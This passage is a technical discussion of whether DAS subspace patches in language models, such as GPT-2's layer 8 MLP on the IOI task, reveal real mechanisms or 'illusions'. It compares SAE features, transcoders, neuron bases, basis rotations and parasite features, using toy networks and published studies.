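*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares SAE features with DAS itself rather than with class averages. One of its two tracks tests how well a method locates a variable of a causal model inside a language model. The method maps the hidden vector to new coordinates, then selects those that are supposed to hold the variable. The benchmark patches the selected coordinates and checks whether the language model behaves as the causal model predicts.

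The benchmark compares DAS with SAE features, the hidden vector's plain dimensions, and the whole vector. DAS performed best, and SAE features did no better than plain dimensions. The benchmark has no SAE results for IOI, the task where the dispute began, so it doesn't show how SAE features would do there.

As in CausalGym, the lead of DAS is weak evidence about faithfulness, because an SAE's directions, unlike those of DAS, are fixed before anyone chooses a task. The tie between SAE features and plain dimensions is a bigger problem for the comparison. If a dictionary's entries locate the model's variables no better than arbitrary coordinates do, it is harder to treat the dictionary as a list of those variables.

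*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition on the same benchmark, two kinds of learned map, one orthogonal and one non-linear, also made significant gains over DAS. The non-linear map did about as well as the orthogonal one overall, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions with Qwen-2.5. The organisers ask for more controls to ensure that such maps isolate concepts in the model, since a flexible enough map could itself learn the causal variable. Sutter and colleagues had already shown the extreme case, where a map gets a perfect score on models that can't do the task.

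None of these studies tests whether agreement with SAE features separates directions known to be illusory from directions known to be faithful. The models in which Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways would suit such a test, because researchers can establish which successful patches in those models worked by the wrong mechanism. Without such a test, the argument for the comparison rests on how SAEs and illusory directions are built, and it has weaknesses both when a direction agrees with SAE features and when it doesn't.

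### A match with a direction that nothing reads

An illusory direction can match an SAE feature through its disconnected part, which lies in the null space of W_out. The direction that DAS found in GPT-2's layer 8 MLP has a null-space part of length 0.65, and the two name orders separate clearly along that part. An SAE trained on the MLP's hidden activations could learn a feature there, since the activations vary along that part and the feature would help reconstruct them. If the feature pointed exactly along the null-space part, its cosine similarity with the DAS direction would be 0.65, about eight times the value expected by chance for the closest feature. The feature would also fire on the right prompts, but it couldn't affect the answer because W_out maps it to zero.

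Step 4 detects this case because patching the feature has no effect, provided the researcher patches it through its decoder vector alone. Patching along v again would bring back the dormant part and, with it, the original effect.

The comparison works less well in the three-unit network. Its states all have the form (x, 0, x), so for positive inputs an SAE needs only one feature, with decoder vector (1, 0, 1)/√2. The third unit, which the network uses, and the first unit, which does not affect the output, both have a similarity of 0.71 with this feature. The illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has a similarity of 0.5, exactly the average for a random direction in three dimensions. Ranking by similarity therefore puts the third unit above the illusory direction but cannot separate the third unit from the first. Patching the feature doesn't distinguish the two units either. It changes the state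 from (1, 0, 1) to (5, 0, 5) and the output from 1 to 5, even though half of the feature's squared length lies along the first unit.

One remedy is to multiply both the learned direction and the decoder vectors by W_out before comparing them, which limits the comparison to what the MLP writes. Like the row-space test, this needs more than one output. If a second output reads only the third unit, the SAE feature and the third unit both write along (1, 1), so their similarity is 1. The first unit writes nothing. The illusory direction writes along (1, 0), and its similarity to the SAE feature falls to 0.71, close to the average of 0.64 for random directions in a plane.

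### Missing, split and combined features

A mismatch between a patched direction and an SAE's features is also hard to interpret, because the SAE may lack a feature for something the model uses. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream typically made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Researchers can overlook this damage because they usually report it on a linear scale of loss. An SAE that captured only half of the model's features, or even a tenth, might still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

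Makelov and colleagues found an example on IOI. The queries of name mover head 10.0 carry both the subject's name and the indirect object's name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Over a wide range of training settings, their SAEs consistently learned features for individual indirect objects but few for individual subjects. The indirect object vectors are slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues artificially shrank them, the SAEs learned more subject features. They call this effect, in which a larger signal keeps an SAE from learning features for a smaller one at the same site, occlusion. Because of it, a faithful direction for the subject's name would have had few matches in those dictionaries.

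The SAEs had a different problem with name order. In the same queries, they often split it into ten or more features, each firing on a small, mostly separate group of prompts with the same order. Those groups had no clear meaning. Overfitting probably doesn't explain all of this, because SAEs trained from other random seeds or on other datasets found features that were more similar than expected by chance. Makelov and colleagues also built a toy case with activations drawn from two clusters. A large enough SAE with suitably random features had a lower loss there than the ideal SAE, which had one feature per cluster.

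Feature splitting weakens the first and third steps of the comparison. If v is an equally weighted sum of ten perpendicular features, its cosine similarity with each is 1/√10, or 0.32. With 50 features it would be 0.14, no higher than for the closest of 25,000 random vectors. A feature that fires on a tenth of the prompts with one name order, and on no other prompts, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.1, so its F1 is only 0.18.

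The sparsity penalty can also favour features that combine properties. Suppose each state is p + q, where p is one of two unit vectors for name order, q is one of two for some other binary property, and all four vectors are perpendicular to each other. An SAE that learned the four vectors separately would need two features per state, each with an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. An SAE that learned the four combinations (p + q)/√2 would need only one feature per state, with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both would rebuild the states perfectly. In the second SAE, the name-order direction, (p₁ − p₂)/√2, has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 or −0.5 with each feature. Later layers might read name order by itself, but rebuilding its direction from this SAE would take the difference between two features, such as (p₁ + q₁)/√2 and (p₂ + q₁)/√2.

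### Features of the activations and features of the model

These failures all occur because an SAE trained to reconstruct activations describes their distribution, which contains structure that the model's later computations ignore. Some of this structure comes from the text, which has many regularities that the model never learned to use. Some is a by-product of computation. For example, an MLP may need ten hidden units to approximate one function of its input. The activations then vary along several directions, but W_out reads only one combination of them, and the activations alone don't show which one.

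Experiments on random networks support this argument. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. A language model's descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as its descriptions of features from trained transformers. An interpretable feature can therefore reflect the input text rather than any computation the network learned.

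The same could happen with the random MLP that Makelov and colleagues ran beside GPT-2's layer 8. That MLP's hidden activations should still encode name order, so an SAE trained on them could well learn features for it, and the direction that DAS found there might match one of those features. The match would not be evidence about the model, which doesn't use that MLP. To use SAE agreement as evidence, a researcher should therefore train a second SAE on a random copy of the layer and check that the SAE trained on the real layer gives a clearly better match.

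### Dictionaries trained on downstream effect

Some dictionaries are trained using information about later computation. An end-to-end SAE is trained by replacing the activation with its reconstruction, running the remaining layers, and minimising the difference between the model's original and new outputs, along with a sparsity penalty. Training therefore no longer rewards features for variation that never affects the output.

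This objective reintroduces the weakness of DAS. In the three-unit network, an end-to-end SAE has to write a vector that produces the output x, and it can use any direction that the output weights read. The sparsity penalty favours the direction with the largest effect per unit of length, which is (0, 2, 1)/√5. Four fifths of its squared length lies along the second unit, which is 0 in every ordinary run.

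| Direction | Similarity with the ordinary SAE's feature | Similarity with the end-to-end SAE's feature |
|---|---|---|
| third unit (used) | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| first unit (disconnected) | 0.71 | 0 |
| second unit (dormant) | 0 | 0.89 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 (illusory) | 0.5 | 0.63 |

The ordinary SAE doesn't detect that the first unit is disconnected, and the end-to-end SAE doesn't detect that the second is dormant. The illusory direction even looks better than the faithful one when the end-to-end feature is the reference. Adding the second output again removes the problem. Only the third unit can then produce both outputs correctly without wasted length, so the end-to-end feature lies exactly along it. Penalizing changes in later layers' activations works similarly, because the dictionary then has to match more than the final answer.

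Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a wide, sparse hidden layer, so its decoder vectors lie in the residual stream. It is trained on outputs the MLP actually produces, and these contain nothing from the null space of W_out. To check a hidden direction v, a researcher would therefore compare W_out v with the transcoder's decoder vectors. This seems the most promising option for an MLP. In GPT-2's layer 8, patching the DAS direction makes the MLP write a name-order signal that it hardly writes in unpatched runs. A good transcoder should have no feature that writes this signal according to name order, although nobody appears to have checked. It may still have a feature that writes in a similar direction for an unrelated reason, so the researcher would also have to check when the feature fires.

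Transcoders are approximations too, and they can miss or split features just as SAEs can.

### Single neurons as the comparison

An MLP's neurons provide a list of directions that requires no additional training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as writing along one fixed direction, its column of W_out, by an amount that depends on its activation. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the neuron axes are part of the computation. In the purely linear three-unit network, by contrast, the hidden layer could be rotated without changing the network's output.

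Researchers had largely given up on neurons as a unit of analysis. A 2023 article on SAEs in the Transformer Circuits Thread argued that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, and proposed learned features as a replacement. Several 2026 studies have reopened the question of whether neurons are a useful unit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control subject-verb agreement.

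Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons write as well as what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in two unrelated facts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name. The neuron's output, which is what later layers read, is simple, even though a list of its firing conditions would make it look like a mixture.

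*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) found that removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each forward pass in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. It also found that most neurons have either one computational role or one that matters far more than the rest. The sparsity figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 models with the same allowed rise in loss. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

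Researchers still disagree about how many neurons have a single meaning. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most do. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still seem to have mixed meanings.

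A neuron doesn't need a single meaning to be useful for checking a patch. The patch changes neuron i by (v·Δ)v_i, where v_i is the i-th entry of v, and going from the base input to the source input changes it by Δ_i. A researcher can compare the two changes for each neuron after multiplying both by the neuron's output weights. In the three-unit network, the illusory patch changes the units by (2, 2, 0), while the natural change is (4, 0, 4). The illusory patch's whole effect on the output comes from the second unit, which doesn't change between the two inputs. The faithful patch changes only the third unit, by its natural amount of 4. The comparison therefore separates the two directions even with a single output, which neither the row-space test nor either kind of SAE did.

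A real MLP will rarely give such a clear result. If v is spread evenly over 3,072 neurons, each entry is about 0.018, so the patch moves each neuron by less than 2% of the patch's total size. Every neuron could stay within its natural range even if their combination was unnatural, as in the distributed pathways that Liu and Chen planted. Hardly any single neuron is disconnected either, and a null-space direction in GPT-2 is a combination of neurons whose outputs cancel.

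The neuron-by-neuron list could still help with the layer 8 MLP, where the total output along the direction that the name movers read hardly depends on name order. That total could be small because no neuron contributes much, or because two groups of neurons make large contributions of opposite sign. Patching the whole state gives nearly the same result in both cases, but the individual neurons' natural contributions would differ.

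## Whether the label "illusion" is justified

A component whose contributions add up to almost nothing may be inactive, or it may contain parts that cancel each other out. The dispute over the word "illusion" is largely about which description to prefer. Both groups accept the same algebra and got nearly the same IIA in GPT-2's layer 8 MLP, but they disagree about what to conclude about the model from a successful patch there.

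### What each side claims

Makelov and colleagues start from the premise that researchers want a patch to work if and only if the patched direction is faithful to the model's computation. The layer 8 direction fails this condition because the MLP writes very little about name order in unpatched runs, and the patch makes it write a strong signal. A researcher would be wrong to conclude from the patch that the MLP normally supplies that signal.

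Wu and colleagues reject the label and call these cases "simply discoveries about distributed representations", meaning concepts spread over many units. Their main argument is that a network's states vary in whatever directions its inputs and earlier layers produce, and this variation need not be at right angles to the null space of later weights. Even a patch on a single neuron usually has a null-space part. Defining an illusion by reliance on the null space would therefore include patches that everyone accepts, as Wu and colleagues' row-space counterexample showed.

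This is a good objection to using the null-space part alone as the criterion, but it is weaker against the dormant part of Makelov and colleagues' account. Natural variation in null directions explains how DAS could find a name-order signal in the layer 8 MLP, but not how that signal would reach the output in an unpatched run.

The two groups also use different standards of faithfulness. Wu and colleagues consider a causal model a faithful explanation of how the network behaves under the researcher's interventions if its IIA is 100%. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the three-unit network meets that standard. Makelov and colleagues ask about runs without interventions.

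### An author on both sides

Atticus Geiger, the first author of the paper that introduced DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. He had already received thanks in the 2023 version for help with the writing and for "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative".

The conference version by Makelov and colleagues keeps "illusion" in its title, and its abstract says that naive subspace interventions can produce interpretability illusions. The introduction says that patching can "fabricate" a variable instead of robustly locating one that the model uses in many contexts, and that this effect seems strongest when the method overfits a small dataset. The main text omits the long version's discussion of whether the MLP might contain parts that cancel each other out and whether components are the right units.

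The conference version therefore keeps the claim but puts more emphasis on overfitting. Overfitting doesn't describe the layer 8 direction very well, since that direction works on new names, objects and sentences. Geiger co-wrote both papers, which suggests that the two sides agree on the technical findings but doesn't show that either gave up its interpretation.

### Rotating the hidden layer

In the three-unit network, calling (1, 1, 0)/√2 illusory depends on describing the hidden layer by its three units. Makelov and colleagues point this out themselves and describe the same layer with three other perpendicular directions:

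- a = (1, 1, 0)/√2
- b = (−1, 1, −2)/√6
- c = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

For an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). Taking the dot product of each direction with both gives:

| Direction | Value on input x | Output weight | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | x/√2 | √2 | x |
| b | −3x/√6 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | √3 | 0 |

The network still copies its input to its output, but the signal now travels along direction a, which looked illusory before. Direction b is now disconnected, and direction c is dormant.

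The third unit has also changed roles. In the new coordinates, (0, 0, 1) = −0.82b + 0.58c, a mix of the disconnected direction b and the dormant direction c. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 adds −3.27b + 2.31c to the state. The b part does nothing, and the c part raises the output by 2.31 × √3 = 4. By the same reasoning used to call direction a illusory, the third unit is now the illusory direction.

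### Checks that depend on the basis

A check that uses only lengths, dot products and outputs gives the same result in either set of coordinates. In this network, such a check can measure only how far the state moves along a direction per unit of input, and how much the output changes per unit of movement along it. Whenever patching a direction works perfectly, these two numbers multiply to 1.

| Direction | Movement per unit of input | Output per unit of movement |
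|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| third unit | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| (0, 2, 1)/√5 | 0.45 | 2.24 |

The directions at the top follow the natural variation more closely, and those at the bottom follow the output weights. A check could rank directions by either number, but the numbers give no basis for calling the third unit faithful and the direction below it illusory. Ranking from most to least natural variation would put (1, 0, 1)/√2 above both.

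The neuron-by-neuron comparison separated the two directions, but only because it uses the units as its axes. If we repeat it along a, b and c instead, the result reverses. Patching a changes only a, by its natural amount, while the whole effect of patching the third unit comes through c, which doesn't change between the two inputs.

We can settle the matter by adding a second output that reads only the third unit. Patching the third unit then changes both outputs correctly, while patching direction a leaves the second output unchanged, and this difference holds in any basis. We therefore have less freedom to redescribe a network in which many components read the same activations, although a researcher who scores only one answer may miss the difference.

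*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) offers another way to choose a basis. It looks for subspaces with low mutual information, meaning that knowing the value in one helps little in predicting the value in another. It argues that this avoids the illusion, because an illusory direction shares a lot of information with the rest of the state. In the three-unit network, however, the third unit also does, because the first unit always has the same value as the third. The criterion would favour (1, 0, 1)/√2, which contains all the variation, and would reject both the third unit and the illusory direction.

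### Reading the network as x − x + x

Wu and colleagues rotate only the first two units and leave the third alone. The new axes are (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2. On an input x their values are x/√2 and −x/√2, and both have an output weight of √2. The network then computes

x − x + x = x

On this reading, the network makes three copies of its input, and two of them cancel. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the formula correctly predicts the result of every patch. Patching the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 replaces the first term and gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Patching the other new axis gives 1 − 5 + 1 = −3, patching both gives 5 − 5 + 1 = 1, and patching the third unit gives 1 − 1 + 5 = 5.

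Wu and colleagues see this as a case of multiple causal abstractions, where more than one high-level account fits the same network. Causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, concerns whether two systems behave alike under a given set of interventions, and doesn't establish that they have the same internal structure. Matching more of the hidden state could narrow the choice, but Wu and colleagues expect complex models to have several fully correct abstractions even then.

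In this small network, "x − x + x" and "0 + 0 + x" are two ways of writing the same computation, so no patch could favour either. Whether the layer 8 MLP supplies name order in ordinary runs is a different kind of question, because what the MLP writes without patching would differ depending on the answer.

### Reasons to prefer one description

Makelov and colleagues take the possibility of cancelling parts seriously. They admit that it is hard to define the true mechanistic explanation of a model, and that component-level explanations don't obviously take priority over subspace-level ones. They still think it more likely that the MLP plays no meaningful role in the task.

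Makelov and colleagues argue that strong features which almost exactly cancel should be rare. Some components are known to oppose each other. In the IOI circuit, for example, Wang and colleagues found negative heads, which lower the score of the name that the name movers raise. Makelov and colleagues also mention heads that suppress copying, but they find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components would contain a balanced pair of such features.

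The cancellation in an illusory pair follows from the definitions and needs no fine-tuning by training, which weakens the argument from improbability. For any disconnected direction d and dormant direction m, patching (d + m)/√2 and patching (d − m)/√2 have equal and opposite effects on the MLP's output.

The same algebra gives a better reason to doubt that the two halves are separate mechanisms. If m never varies, the values along the two mixed directions always rise and fall together, so only an intervention can activate one without the other. Negative heads, by contrast, are separate components with their own weights, and their contributions needn't match those of the name movers on every prompt.

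Makelov and colleagues also appeal to the sparsity of known circuits. Researchers usually find that most components, including most MLPs, matter little for a given task. If DAS can find a working direction in every MLP between a writer and a reader, at least some of those directions are probably illusory. This argument applies to MLPs as a group and can't be used to identify which ones are uninvolved. It also relies partly on component-level patching, which measures net effects and would miss parts of an MLP whose effects cancel out. Someone who thinks such parts exist can therefore question the evidence for sparsity.

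The random-weight control avoids that problem, because the random MLP contributed nothing to unpatched runs. Applying the x − x + x reading there would mean that random weights also contain two opposing copies of name order. This is consistent, but a reading that also applies to random weights gives no information about what GPT-2 learned.

### Whether components are the right units

The rotation argument is harder to apply to GPT-2 than to the three-unit network. A rotation that gave the MLP direction the role of the faithful one would have to mix the MLP's hidden activations with the residual stream, which carries the genuine name-order signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if researchers may mix components freely, calling the MLP direction illusory is "much more tenuous".

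They defend the boundaries between components with evidence that components do different work. Tasks that manipulate text in the prompt, such as IOI, rely mostly on attention heads, while studies have linked MLPs to recalling facts and common word pairs. An explanation that mixed the two would probably be more complicated and less principled.

Grant and colleagues describe a view in which subspaces are the basic units of representation. On this view, boundaries between neurons matter less, because patching a neuron is subspace patching along that neuron's axis. Many other forms of patching are also special cases of subspace patching. Wu and colleagues stress that methods restricted to individual neurons miss structure distributed across many neurons.

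Even so, the boundary around an MLP isn't arbitrary, because the layer's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. A rotated mixture of MLP activations and the residual stream can preserve the final output, but it doesn't correspond to a step the model performs. If an explanation should follow the model's own steps, the MLP direction deserves more suspicion than (1, 1, 0)/√2 does in a purely linear network.

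### More than one perfect explanation

The problem extends beyond disconnected directions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues tested whether standard criteria single out one explanation of a network. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the criteria. A full explanation must specify both the algorithm and where in the network it runs.

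One study used networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. For a network computing XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, it found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly and 159 perfect mappings between candidate algorithms and parts of the network. The same algorithm could fit several subspaces with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. Preferring sparse explanations didn't reliably narrow the candidates to one.

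These results support Wu and colleagues' expectation that several abstractions will fit. They also undermine any claim that a perfect IIA identifies the only place where a model stores a variable. However, exhaustive counts are possible only for tiny networks, and a language model trained on many tasks at once may allow fewer alternatives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) connects non-identifiability to practical failures. Explanations that fit the same data can make different predictions on new data, and a larger space of hypotheses makes it more likely that a false one will fit. The paper also cautions that identifiability is only an analogy here, because researchers haven't yet formulated interpretability as a statistical inference problem.

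Several explanations can fit the same patches without being equally good. Some may be different notations for the same computation, as x − x + x and x are. Others may imply different results for unpatched runs, in which case more measurements can rule some of them out.

### Spurious features without a null space

The most recent paper in the dispute, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), drops the null space from the definition. It describes patches that link two causally unrelated directions, one that separates the model's states by some property of the input and another that changes the output when the states are moved along it. The paper calls this combination a parasite feature and treats Makelov and colleagues' illusions as a special case.

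In their opening example, we add a neuron to a language model. The neuron records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine, but has no outgoing weights. A patch could combine that neuron with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping "man" for "woman" would then change "is" to "are", although verb number doesn't depend on the subject's gender in English or in the model.

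In real models the property can lie along a direction that later layers read for other purposes, so Wu and colleagues' point about null spaces doesn't justify the patch. The output direction may also be active on other sentences. This differs less from Makelov and colleagues' account than it seems, because they define dormancy relative to a set of prompts. All the subjects in this experiment are singular, so the number direction could be dormant on these prompts and active on others.

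Sutter and colleagues prove that if the two directions separate the states and control the output clearly enough, some invertible linear map will make the false feature pass the test. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In their experiments, they used a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, which is slightly more flexible than DAS. This produced strong effects on the grammar task in Pythia-1B, where plain rotations did less well.

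The grammar example has a weakness as a counterexample because a simple comparison shows that its invented rule is wrong. If the source and base are the same sentence about a woman, the rule predicts "are", but the patch changes nothing and the model still gives "is" a higher probability.

A second experiment, on two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, is more troubling because the hypothesis was plausible. The model might represent whether the ones digits add up to 10 or more, and use that to increase the tens digit. The flexible map could control the tens digit as this hypothesis predicts using two dimensions, but removing those dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points.

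This is fairly strong evidence that the model doesn't need those dimensions, but the small drop is still about two and a half times the spread in the control. Later layers may also compensate for what is missing, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge.

The researchers also mapped the outputs across the two dimensions. For both spurious features, the inputs separated along one diagonal and the outputs along the other. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the prompts lay in the regions that produced their own answers. The researchers treat a right angle between the two directions as one sign that the directions are unrelated, but they don't require it.

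Sutter and colleagues' account depends on the two directions being "causally independent", a term they use informally because it is hard to define for a neural network. They offer conditions that should usually be enough, such as the properties being unrelated in the training data. That condition works for gender and verb number, but it can't settle the layer 8 case because both directions there concern name order.

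### Three claims a patch might support

Much of the disagreement is easier to handle if researchers say which of three claims a patch is meant to support: that changing the state along a direction changes the answer, that the state encodes the concept along that direction, or that the model uses variation along that direction to produce its answer.

| Claim | Direction in the layer 8 MLP | Direction in the residual stream after layer 8 |
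|---|---|---|
| changing it changes the answer | partly (FLDD 46.7%, IIA 4.2%) | yes (FLDD 140.7%, IIA 74.8%) |
| the state carries name order along it | yes, mostly in the part that W_out ignores | yes |
| the model uses this variation in ordinary runs | little evidence | yes, with known writers and readers |

A successful patch on new prompts directly supports only the claim that the direction can control the model's output. To test whether the direction carries information about the feature, the researcher has to examine unpatched states. Even both findings together don't show that the model uses the direction, because one part of it may vary with the feature while a different part produces the patch's effect.

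*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability by explanations that are, among other things, ontic and causal-mechanistic. Roughly, they must concern things that exist in the network and trace the process from beginning to end. By that standard, showing that a direction controls the output or carries information is evidence towards an explanation, but only the claim that the model uses the direction is an explanation.

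If we accept the MLP as a meaningful unit, "illusion" is a reasonable word for the mistaken conclusion that GPT-2 uses the layer 8 MLP direction to track name order. It doesn't suit the patch itself, because the patch really does change the model's output. That effect is enough for someone who only wants to edit a fact, even if the patch works by activating a dormant pathway.
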